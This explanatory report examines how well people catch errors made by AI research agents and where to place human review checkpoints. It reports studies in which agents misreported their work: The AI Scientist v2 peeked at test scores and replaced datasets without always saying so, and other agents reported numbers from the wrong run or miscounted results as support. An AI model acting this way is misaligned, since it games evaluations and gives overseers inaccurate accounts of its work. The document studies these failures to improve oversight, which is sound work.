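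The formula also understates the risk from errors that occur together. Two independent reviewers who each catch 60% of errors let 16% through. If both overlook the same kinds of error, as two AI reviewers built on the same model might, as many as 40% get through. When errors are correlated between runs, the expected cost is the same but very bad outcomes are more likely, as with the faulty script. If many groups use the same model, they may also publish the same mistake and take each other's results as confirmation.

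Finally, L usually includes only what the group would lose. A wrong estimate of a drug's effect might set the group back a few weeks and force an embarrassing correction, while harming patients and other researchers far more. A group can add these losses to L when it has a reasonable estimate of them. When it doesn't, for example when survey participants' medical histories might leak, it should first decide what the agent may never do, and then use the formula only to choose among the remaining arrangements.

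## Estimating how many AI errors a reviewer will catch

Whether a review is worth doing depends partly on the catch rate d, but the value of 0.6 in the survey example was invented. Nobody appears to have measured d for scientists reviewing an AI system's work in their own projects, which is the case that matters most to a research group. Most measurements come from doctors, education experts and paid online workers. The studies of scientists mainly record how they say they check the work, or how accurate it was after it was checked.

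A reviewer may catch few errors because they are hard to see, because she has too little time, or because she trusts the system too much. Only the last of these is automation bias. To demonstrate it, an experiment has to compare the reviewer with people who do the same task without AI, or who believe that the suggestion came from a person. The cost formula works whatever the cause, but a group that wants to raise d needs to know the cause, because an extra hour doesn't help a reviewer who wouldn't recognise the error.

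### Following bad advice and missing what nobody flagged

People make a commission error when they follow wrong automated advice, and an omission error when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Suppose an agent building the survey sample recommends dropping the self-employed as outliers. A researcher who agrees without checking makes a commission error. If the agent's list of data problems leaves out the "no answer" code 99 and she checks only the list, she makes an omission error. A gate helps more with the commission error, because it shows her the proposed exclusion. To catch the omission error, she would have to inspect the data, which is the work she delegated.

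Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier experiments and explained both kinds of error largely by attention. When manual tasks compete for people's attention, they become complacent about the automated task and watch it less closely. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they have no reason to change, and they are looking elsewhere when an error does occur. Complacency and automation bias both affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice didn't remove complacency, and training or instructions didn't prevent automation bias. Automation bias also affected teams as well as individuals, so adding a second reviewer may help less than a group expects.

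People may follow wrong advice because deferring to a good system can be sensible, and not only because they are inattentive. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, a reviewer working alone is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The system is right and the reviewer wrong in 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%. When exactly one of them is right, it is the system 83% of the time. A reviewer who can't tell these cases apart does best by always deferring, and then her catch rate is zero. So d may fall as AI systems improve, even if reviewers stay as careful as before. The review is only useful if something in the particular case shows her that the system is wrong.

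### Doctors given wrong suggestions

The best-known experiment tested mammogram reading, which is very different from research. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category with each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

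| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The table may understate how many errors the radiologists noticed, because anyone who rejected a wrong suggestion but then chose another wrong category was counted as wrong. The experiment also compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the same people would have rated those 12 mammograms without a suggestion. Sánchez adds that the 30% error rate is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings.

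A smaller study includes the missing comparison, but for omission errors. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity, or share of cancers found, was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The lack of prompts seems to have made them miss nearly half of the cancers they would otherwise have found. The exact size of the drop is very uncertain because the study had only ten readers and its test set was deliberately full of AI errors.

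Sánchez also reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Some received a language model's normal suggestions, while others received suggestions with serious errors in three of six written cases. The second group reasoned less accurately. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about training, but the trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

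Pathologists appear to have done much better. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 560 AI-supported assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold only 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one, so the paper reports an automation bias rate of 38/560, or about 7%.

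That 7% isn't comparable with the radiologists' figures because the 560 assessments include all those in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert, and so could not have misled anyone. If the AI contradicted a correct first estimate in, say, 100 of the 560, the experts gave way in 38% of those cases. Time pressure left the frequency at about 7% but appeared to make the resulting errors larger. Under the attention account, errors should also have become more frequent, so this result supports it only in part.

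### Checking numbers and marks

Researchers often have to check whether somebody copied the right number out of a table. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave this task to 2,784 paid online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A line above each table gave a value "according to the AI", and the worker marked it correct or incorrect. The researchers had actually written the values themselves to control the errors. They measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

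The catch rate varied widely with the kind of error. Workers caught 82% of slips such as two confused digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of mistakes that required understanding the definitions in the tutorial. If the four wrong values were one digit slip, one wrong year, one wrong category and one misapplied definition, the average catch rate would be about 67%.

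Beck and colleagues also randomly varied three features of the task, including whether the first three suggestions were all right (for half of the workers) or all wrong (for the other half). This made no meaningful difference to how workers treated the remaining seven suggestions. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of workers didn't either, though it may have been too small, or seemed too hard to win, to motivate anyone.

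The third feature did have an effect. Some workers had to type in the correct value whenever they marked one as incorrect, and they flagged fewer values and accepted more wrong ones than workers who only had to click. But they also rejected fewer correct values, so their overall accuracy was no worse. It was 68% against 66% in the simple comparison, and the regression showed no difference. For a group worried about uncaught errors, the number of wrong values accepted matters more than overall accuracy.

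The strongest predictor of performance was the workers' attitude to AI, which Beck and colleagues measured in a separate survey a week earlier. Sceptical workers caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct values. Attitudes were not randomly assigned, and fewer than half of the workers had taken the survey, so sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that matter. Workers spent about as long on tables with wrong values as on tables with right ones (54 and 55 seconds). The time a reviewer spends at a gate may therefore be a poor sign of whether she has noticed an error.

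This experiment measures catch rates well, but it can't separate automation bias from the ordinary difficulty of spotting errors, because nobody checked values that carried a human label. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) varied the label by asking education experts to review student work with a deliberately wrong mark, attributed to either a person or an AI system. The researchers then measured how far each expert's revised mark was from an objective rating. When the original mark was too harsh, the remaining gap was 22% larger under the AI label, so an expert who would have left a gap of 10 points under the human label would leave about 12. When the original mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

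Since the student work was identical, the 22% is good evidence of extra deference to AI, though the effect is modest and appears in only one direction. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of it to the experts' belief that the algorithm was capable and responsible. That explanation is less certain than the effect, because the experiment randomised the labels but not the beliefs. Sánchez cites another experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' diagnoses by a similar amount whether they thought it came from AI or a human expert. Much of the problem is probably that people find it hard to reject a suggestion, whoever made it.

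### Data extraction in systematic reviews

A systematic review gathers the studies on a question and extracts the same data from each, such as the number of patients and the size of the effect. It is one of the few kinds of research in which people have tested human checking of AI output within real projects. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared the traditional process with one in which Claude extracted the data and a person verified them. Blinded adjudicators judged the results, but Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether two extractions agreed still required subjective judgement.

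For what appears to be this study, *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis* cites an accuracy of 91.0% for AI-assisted extraction, over 9,341 data items from 63 studies. It would be easy to read this as a catch rate of 91%, but it means that 9% of the items were still wrong at the end. If a share e of the items was wrong before the check, and the checkers introduced no new errors, then

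d = 1 − 0.09/e.

If e was 12%, the checkers caught 25% of the errors, and if it was 27%, they caught 67%. Both starting rates are plausible. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, which tested a tool on studies in health economics and outcomes research, found an average accuracy of 72.93%, or an error rate of about 27%. But the tools and the studies differed, so we can't combine that figure with the 91.0% accuracy after checking to obtain d. To calculate d, we need the accuracy of the same work before and after the check.

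In the health economics test, an average of 13% of the items were incorrect and another 13% were incomplete or missing, so checkers have to look for omissions as well as wrong values. A checker can compare an incorrect value with the original paper, but for a missing value she has to search the paper for something that may not be there.

Newer models seem to make fewer outright mistakes, but they still leave things out. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on orthopaedic research and found that most faults were missing details, such as the range around an average. The paper says a human checker can easily fill these in, but that may be optimistic, since the mammogram readers missed many cancers that the AI hadn't marked. In other cases, the models attached a surgical technique to the wrong operation, such as the first surgery instead of a later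 revision. These errors resemble the values taken from the wrong row or column in the emissions tables, which people caught about three-quarters of the time.

### How scientists check code

There is good evidence on how scientists say they check code they produce with AI. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 written accounts from a survey in the summer of 2025. Each researcher described one recent programming task, how they used an AI tool for it and how they decided the result was acceptable. An account could mention several checks.

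| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Used knowledge of the field or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or published work | 8.9% |
| Compared with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague or supervisor | 2.0% |
| Checked the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |

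Running a script reveals mistakes that stop it, but wouldn't reveal the survey script's mistake with the code 99. Comparing the output with a known result is much more likely to expose that kind of error, but only about one in 13 accounts mentioned this comparison.

Respondents' confidence in their own checking was not reliably related to the checks they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task. Less experienced programmers trusted the tool more than themselves, while experienced programmers trusted themselves more, yet both groups described similar checks. A colleague's certainty that the code works is therefore weak evidence that she tested it well.

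These accounts may make scientists look more careless than they are. Respondents may not have mentioned every check they did, and O'Brien and colleagues counted only those stated explicitly. Some tasks were also small enough to check by looking at the result, such as giving each bar in a chart a different colour. In their programming generally, 28.7% of the respondents regularly used unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically, and 33.6% regularly used code review. The much lower figures in the table could mean that they skip these safeguards when AI writes the code, or that they described tasks too minor to need them. Nearly all respondents worked in the United States, and most used ChatGPT as their main tool.

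A catch rate can't be calculated from the survey because nobody knows how many errors the code contained. But the survey is a reason to split d into the share of the output that the reviewer examines and the share of errors she finds in that part. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians who used AI to draft medical documents reported checking 70% of the drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, while those who had already seen errors checked more. If a reviewer examines 70% of the output and finds 67% of the errors there, as the online workers may have done, d is 0.7 × 0.67 ≈ 0.47. This assumes that errors are as common in the part she skips, so d is higher if she concentrates on the passages most likely to be wrong.

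The best evidence on statistical work is the 2024 experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, in which ChatGPT-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as human-only teams. This is only weak evidence of automation bias. The errors were in published code, not in ChatGPT's answers, so the only form of automation bias that fits is omission error, where the teams may have looked less carefully because ChatGPT's answers didn't mention a problem. Writing prompts and reading answers would also have left them less time for the code. They reproduced the results almost as quickly as the human-only teams, but they could have lost more time later. They also found slightly more minor errors, which suggests that they were still looking, perhaps in different places.

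### Invented references at NeurIPS

Language models sometimes invent references, and some now appear in published papers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses cases from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers, and its staff checked each reference that the software flagged. They found 100 references that were probably invented in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned, even though three to five expert reviewers had read each paper.

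The problem extends beyond NeurIPS. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one such reference at three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 3 invented references in the proceedings of the SIGCSE technical symposium for 2025 and 17 in those for 2026. One reference in that study had a real title and the right venue but entirely wrong authors, so a reader who recognised the title might easily have accepted it.

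Every one of these references got past both the authors and the reviewers, so the checks failed, but this doesn't prove that anyone showed automation bias. Reviewers at NeurIPS were assessing a paper by their colleagues and may not have known that a machine had supplied part of it. Many reviewers probably never look up references, whoever wrote them. The authors are more likely to have shown automation bias, since somebody presumably accepted a model's output without checking it, but the cause could have been haste rather than misplaced trust.

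The cases also don't give a catch rate, because we see only the invented references that were published. The 53 published papers would look the same whether reviewers had caught invented references in 477 other papers (a 90% catch rate) or in none (0%).

In *Computers can help us to do science*, Stevance quotes the NeurIPS board's response that incorrect references don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content, and criticises it as a relaxed attitude to scientific rigour. The board is right that a sound experiment remains sound if one of the paper's citations is false. But references are among the easiest claims in a paper to check, so an invented one is a reason to ask whether anyone checked the harder ones.

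### Experts on familiar tasks, and people who trust AI too little

Some studies find little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews studies of systems that explain their recommendations. Nine found automation bias and four didn't. Of the studies that found it, five gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and two gave people with relevant expertise unfamiliar work. In the other three, experts did tasks like those in their own jobs, and the evidence of bias was much weaker. (These add up to ten studies, not nine, so at least one was probably counted twice.) All four studies that found no bias also gave experts familiar tasks.

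This is encouraging for a researcher who reviews her own project, because she knows the data and will have to defend the result. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to check properly. Still, seven studies of different tasks are weak evidence, and failing to find a bias in a small study doesn't show that it is absent. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions were experts too, though their mammogram ratings had no consequences. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the outcome.

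People also reject correct advice. In one of the emissions tables, only 21% of workers accepted the AI's correct value, and seeing why it was correct required knowing about two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) cites experiments by Fiedler and Döpke in which evaluators preferred academic texts labelled as human to identical texts labelled as AI-generated, even when the labels were false.

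In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians evidently didn't use much of what the model could have told them. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked poor questions, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

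The earlier formula leaves out the cost of false alarms, when a reviewer rejects a correct output. If a reviewer rejects a share o of the correct outputs, and each rejection costs as much as a repair (f), the average cost of a run rises by (1 − p) × o × f. In the survey example, rejecting one correct sample in ten adds 0.95 × 0.1 × $200 = $19 per run. A group that measures d should therefore also count false alarms.

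### What happens to skills

A reviewer's catch rate may also change over the years if she stops doing the work she reviews. Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI, and it wasn't a randomised trial. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).

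That is a relative fall of about 21%, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0089). But the patients after the introduction may have differed from those before, or something else may have changed during the six months. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors would have recovered with practice. Randomised trials have found that similar AI tools raise detection while in use. In one trial, 54.8% of colonoscopies found an adenoma with the tool, compared with 40.4% without it. A hospital could therefore find more adenomas with the tool than it did before adopting it, but fewer whenever the tool fails.

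None of this evidence comes from scientists who delegated their data cleaning for two years and then had to review a sample of an agent's work. Their task would differ in an important way from that of the doctors, who were looking for adenomas themselves rather than for somebody else's mistakes. If reviewing data cleaning takes the same knowledge as doing it, the scientists would probably get worse at reviewing too. Their motivation may also suffer. Beck and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues in which people who had worked with AI felt more bored and less motivated when they went back to working alone.

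A student who delegates from the start may be worse off, because she has no earlier skill to recover. The surveys can't show whether this is true, but it is a little worrying that the least experienced programmers were the ones who trusted the tool more than themselves.

### A cautious range for d

The available figures for d in research range from about 0.2 to 0.8, so no single value is defensible. Much of the variation seems to come from the kind of error.

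| Error to catch | Who checked | Share caught | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused digits in a copied value | Online workers (Beck and colleagues) | 82% | They examined every value |
| Value from the wrong year or category | Online workers (Beck and colleagues) | About 77% | They examined every value |
| Value that breaks a definition | Online workers (Beck and colleagues) | 31% | No expertise in the subject |
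| Wrong category for a mammogram | Radiologists (Sánchez) | 20% to 46% | Counts correct final ratings |
| Cancer that the AI missed | Screening readers (Sánchez) | 39% | Ten readers |
| Known coding errors in a published study | Human-only teams (Brodeur and colleagues) | About 22% | Human errors, unfamiliar paper, one day |

For errors that a reviewer can see by comparing the output with its source, 0.5 to 0.8 seems a reasonable planning range for the proportion caught. The upper end applies if she examines everything, and the lower end if she examines about 70%. For errors that she can recognise only by understanding the study, a more cautious range of 0.2 to 0.45 seems reasonable. For omissions, assuming more than 0.4 would be unwise. These ranges are judgements, and the true value for a particular group could lie outside them.

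Most serious mistakes in the survey sample can only be caught by someone who understands the work, so the earlier assumption of a 0.6 catch rate looks optimistic. The review would still be worth doing over nearly all of the range from 0.2 to 0.45, since it breaks even at about 0.21.

The experimental catch rates may be too high for everyday work, because someone who rarely encounters errors has less reason to keep looking. The AI was wrong in 30% of the later mammograms and in four of the last seven emissions tables, whereas the survey agent makes a consequential error in one run in 20. However, a scientist whose name will be on the paper has more to lose than an online worker and usually knows far more about the subject, so the rates may instead be too low.

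The catch rate also depends on which errors reach the reviewer. Suppose an agent makes consequential errors in 5% of runs, half of them copying mistakes and half conceptual. If the reviewer catches 80% of the copying mistakes and 30% of the conceptual ones, her overall catch rate is 55%, and errors remain in 2.25% of runs. If a new model makes no copying mistakes, the agent's error rate halves to 2.5%, but her catch rate falls to 30%. Errors then remain in 1.75% of runs, only 22% fewer than before. A group that kept using the 55% catch rate after the update would underestimate the remaining errors, expecting them in about 1.1% of runs.

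A group can estimate its own d by planting known errors in completed runs and counting how many its reviewers find. A small test gives an imprecise estimate. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. The planted errors should resemble the agent's actual mistakes. If all 20 were misplaced decimal points, the test would mostly measure how well reviewers spot that one kind of error. Reviewers who know they are being tested may also look harder than usual, which would make the estimate higher than their everyday catch rate.

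## Placing checkpoints and keeping records

A reviewer who finds an error can act on it only while the group can still change the decision without redoing too much work. Rejecting HLER's women-only sample at the last gate would have thrown away three rounds of revision, whereas rejecting it before the regressions ran would have taken a few minutes. A group therefore has to choose carefully where its workflow stops and make sure that nothing continues after somebody says no.

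### Who decides what in Brain Researcher

*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which software enforces these stops. The system, Brain Researcher, uses AI agents to help scientists analyse brain scans and divides authority between the researcher, a language model and ordinary software.

The language model interprets the request, compares possible analyses and explains the output. It can choose only from the datasets and tools the software provides. The software checks that the necessary files exist, that the plan follows the rules for its method and that each run produced the expected output. The model can't override a failed check, declare a run successful when output is missing or store a claim as accepted without a review verdict. The researcher frames the question, decides which analyses are admissible, approves the plan,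 interprets the results and writes the final claim.

Between planning and running, the workflow stops at a "commitment gate", where the researcher approves, modifies or rejects the plan. By then, the software has checked the plan against hard and soft rules. A hard rule blocks any plan that violates it. For example, a study that predicts behaviour from brain scans needs a list of which participants belong to which training and test groups. If the list is missing, the researcher can't run the plan as it stands, but she can supply the list, choose another kind of analysis or give up. A soft rule lets the plan proceed on a condition. Researchers disagree about a noise-removal step called global signal regression, so a plan that uses it may go ahead if the researcher reports results with and without it, or adds a caveat.

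In a more autonomous mode, a program decides at this gate under a policy that people set beforehand, and benchmark runs can skip human approval. A gate where no named person decides is only an automatic check, so anyone assessing a system described as having a gate should ask who decides there.

The evidence for this design is limited. Seven language models picked an acceptable tool at the first attempt in 93.6% of cases with Brain Researcher and 23.3% without it, but this tested only their choice of tools. Chen and colleagues didn't compare studies with and without a commitment gate, or measure how much of the researchers' time the system took.

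### Before anyone sees the results

People choose samples and models most fairly when they don't know which choice gives the better result, and so do agents. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested this on two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. In machine learning, researchers set aside test data for a single final measurement so that they can't tune a method to it. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst, then reversed the test scores so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score.

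The reversal changed which candidates the systems picked, so they were using the test scores. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 picked the candidate with the worst training and validation results in 49% of 200 trials, compared with none before. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Someone who reads only the finished paper can't tell how the system chose the winning candidate.

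In the survey reanalysis, this gate belongs after the agent proposes a sample and a regression but before anyone fits the regression. The lead researcher decides whether to approve the plan based on the question, the exclusions with their headcounts, the regression formula, the planned robustness checks and a sentence on what result would count against the hypothesis. Neither she nor the agent should see any coefficients yet. She should reject the plan if she can't answer the question with that sample, if an obvious rival explanation would produce the same result, or if no possible result would count against the hypothesis. If she does, the software fits nothing until she approves a new plan.

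She also needs to be able to confirm later that the plan hasn't changed. Brain Researcher can write a "commitment card" with the question, the allowed alternatives and the criteria for success and failure. It then calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. A hash that only the group holds proves fairly little, because somebody could edit the card and calculate a new hash. The group can avoid this by depositing the plan with a public registry that dates it.

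Fixing a plan still leaves room for exploration. In one study, Brain Researcher made 116 attempts at predicting cognitive scores from brain connectivity, and the best predictions correlated at 0.487 with the real scores. The researcher then froze a related method. Its median correlation over ten repeated runs was 0.332, compared with 0.235 for a reconstruction of a published method. Some of the drop from 0.487 is probably due to luck in the search, since the best of many attempts tends to look better than it is. The repeated runs also used the same participants as the search, so the correlation might fall again with new people.

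### Before spending money or material

An analysis that needs few resources can run as soon as the plan passes, but one that needs many warrants another checkpoint, because it could run without errors on mismatched data and use up the whole budget. Brain Researcher checks separately whether an analysis can run and whether its result would be valid for the intended claim. The first check covers things like permissions and installed software, and the second covers things like whether each participant's scan is paired with the right score.

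Suppose the survey agent proposes buying linked earnings records for $6,000 to fill in the missing incomes. The budget holder should decide, with advice from someone who understands the method, after seeing the price, the cheaper alternatives, the results of a small trial and what the group would do next for each possible outcome. They should reject the purchase if the trial fails a validity check, if a cheaper source would do, or if every outcome would lead to the same next step.

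An approval should state an amount and a purpose, so that the agent has to ask again if the price rises to $6,500 or it wants a different dataset. An approval for an experiment that uses up specimens should state how many it may use.

### Before a claim leaves the group

The last checkpoint applies to papers, talks, shared datasets and emails to collaborators, since other people may rely on a result from any of these. The lead researcher decides whether to release the result after a colleague who didn't run the analysis has reviewed it, and either of them can block its release. Both see the draft, the approved plan with every later change, all runs (including failed ones) and the source of each number.

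A yes-or-no verdict is awkward when a claim is partly right. Brain Researcher instead gives each claim one of six verdicts. The examples in the table are invented for the survey.

| Verdict | Rule | Example from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Holds in most admissible analyses, no single defensible choice reverses it, and it passes every check | Schooling predicts occupation in nearly every sample and model |
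| Qualified | Holds only under named conditions | The relationship appears only among women under 40 |
| Revised | Failed a check, and a redesigned version then passed | The group replaces a question about the gender gap with one about women's occupations |
| Blocked | A problem with the data, design or sample size rules out a firm conclusion | Too few women changed their schooling between waves |
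| Rejected | Fails the test that the claim had to pass | The relationship is no stronger than in randomly shuffled data |
| Deferred | Passes internal checks but needs further validation | The claim waits for a second survey |

Blocked, rejected and deferred claims stay in the group's records. Reviewers should reject wording that goes beyond the evidence, such as a causal claim based on an association.

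The "qualified" verdict can be too generous. In a study of schizophrenia, Chen and colleagues' collaborators predicted that summary factors would distinguish patients from healthy people better than individual brain connections would. Only 18.8% of the analyses favoured this prediction, and the individual connections did better overall. The claim still counted as qualified instead of rejected because some families of analyses supported it. With 480 combinations of choices, some family might support almost any claim by chance. A group that uses this verdict should probably name the acceptable conditions in advance, or reviewers will rarely reject a claim.

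### What reviewers need besides the paper

The schizophrenia study also tested the prediction that patients and healthy people would differ more in the connections between brain networks than in those within them. After a server fault, a general-purpose coding agent took over the scoring. It counted every statistically significant difference as support, even when the difference was in the opposite direction from the one predicted, so nearly all the analyses appeared to support the prediction. Brain Researcher's automated review missed the mistake.

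The original summary showed only an unusually consistent finding. A person found the scoring error by inspecting the code, the outputs and a plot of all the results. With correct scoring, 12 of 24 comparisons supported the prediction. These were all the comparisons that used two common measures of correlation, and none of those that used two other measures of connectivity.

Luo and colleagues measured how much logs and code help an auditor. They studied four flaws: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data into training, misusing metrics and reporting only the best results. For each flaw they assembled 200 AI-run research projects, half of which had it. Where a flaw was rare, they planted it by altering a project's code and logs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then audited each project from the paper alone or from the paper, logs and code.

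| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, all four flaws | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Flawed projects detected | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |
| Correct verdicts on leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Correct verdicts on selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor's accuracy was close to chance. Adding the logs and code improved it significantly for all four flaws, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the logs from that of the code. It also doesn't measure how often people would catch the flaws, and a person might need more than an afternoon to read the logs.

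Even with everything available, the auditor raised many false alarms. If 10 of 100 projects were flawed, it would flag about 8 of those 10 and 27 of the 90 sound ones. It is therefore useful for deciding which projects to inspect first, but not for rejecting them.

### Real numbers from the wrong run

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond fabrication* that when a number in an agent's paper was wrong, the agent usually hadn't invented it. They used a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote papers on 15 open research problems, and an AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 papers for integrity. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 of these submissions by hand. Of the 211 that reported results, 53 had no proper support.

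In 47 of the 53 cases, the number was in the agent's files but belonged to something else. The other six numbers were missing from the files. After adjustment for how the researchers chose the sample, about 81% of unsupported numbers came from the wrong source. Some papers gave a standard deviation as a mean, or one run's result as the average of several. In one paper, an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a log entry for a step that took 1.57 seconds.

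Searching the files for a number is therefore a poor check. It accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. A reviewer needs to know which file, run and entry each number came from. This should be easiest for the agent to record as it writes the number. Otherwise, the reviewer has to reconstruct it.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a checker that does some of this automatically, without a language model. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number, then compares the words around the number with the words that label the entry. If C is the set of words around the number and E is the set of words in the entry's label and file path, the score is

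s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|).

Suppose C has nine words, E has four, and they share three. Together they contain ten different words, so the score is 3 / (√10 × √9) ≈ 0.32. The checker then repeats the search with up to ten false values close to the real one. It certifies the number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every false value.

The checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and 78 of those (92%) were properly supported. In a typical paper, it would certify only about a quarter of the results. Most of the numbers it didn't certify were also fine, so a missing certificate is a reason to check the number, not evidence of misconduct.

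### Six ways to review

The table lists six review techniques, with an example of each from the survey and the people or systems involved in the available tests.

| Technique | In the survey | Tested on researchers? |
|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the AI's answer | The researcher writes down how she would treat the missing incomes, then opens the agent's proposal | No. Pathologists worked this way in *Stuck on Suggestions*, which measured their bias and not the benefit of the technique |
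| Approve a plan instead of each action | She approves one design for 300 regressions | Partly. Zhu and colleagues tested human gates, but together with AI approval agents |
| Audit random runs in full | A colleague rebuilds five of the 50 samples from the raw data | No. Chen and colleagues audited their own database this way |
| Plant errors | A colleague miscodes schooling in a finished run | Partly. Brodeur and colleagues measured how many known errors researchers found |
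| Run a second, independent analysis | Another analyst starts from the raw files without seeing the first result | Yes, with 70 teams in brain imaging |
| Ask another model to review | A different model checks every number in the draft | No. The tests compared models with human labels |

Deciding before she sees the agent's answer gives the researcher a record of her own judgement, so she notices when the two differ. She may still defer to the agent, as some of the pathologists did when they replaced correct estimates with wrong ones. Deciding first also takes time, so it suits short, important decisions.

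Approving a plan saves attention, but it protects the group only if the agent follows it. The scoring error in the schizophrenia study appeared after a different agent took over. Chen and colleagues have since added a warning for such takeovers and a check that the direction of a result matches the hypothesis. A group could go further and have its software pause the run whenever the model, the data or the method differs from the approved plan.

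Random audits can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. Chen and colleagues drew 400 random records from Brain Researcher's database of brain research and checked them by hand. They found 280 correct, 45 incomplete or uncertain and 75 wrong. In 37 of the wrong records, the database had stored positions from one standard map of the brain as if they came from another. Repairing the step that imports these positions could correct many records outside the sample. The sample's error rate doesn't apply to the whole database, because the sample contained equal numbers of entries and links, while the database has more than three times as many links as entries.

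Planted errors usually test reviewers, but they can also test agents. Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in a test set, so that a legitimate method should score at most about 80% or 70% on it. In 4 of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 97% or more. It had sometimes replaced the dataset with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself, and the papers didn't always mention this. It hadn't trained on the test data. A group can set a similar trap without knowing in advance what an agent might do wrong.

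A second analysis can show how far a result depends on one analyst's choices. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 70 teams analysed the same brain-imaging dataset. No two teams used the same workflow, and their conclusions differed substantially. When two analyses disagree, neither is necessarily wrong, and the group has to find out which choice caused the disagreement. Agreement means less if both analyses come from agents built on the same model.

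Review by another model is cheap, but the evidence on it is mixed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same guide and evidence that their human labellers had used. It accepted 95% of the supported numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, whereas the checker accepted only 7 of the unsupported ones. All 19 were real numbers from the wrong source. The two methods worked better together. In the part of the sample that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were supported.

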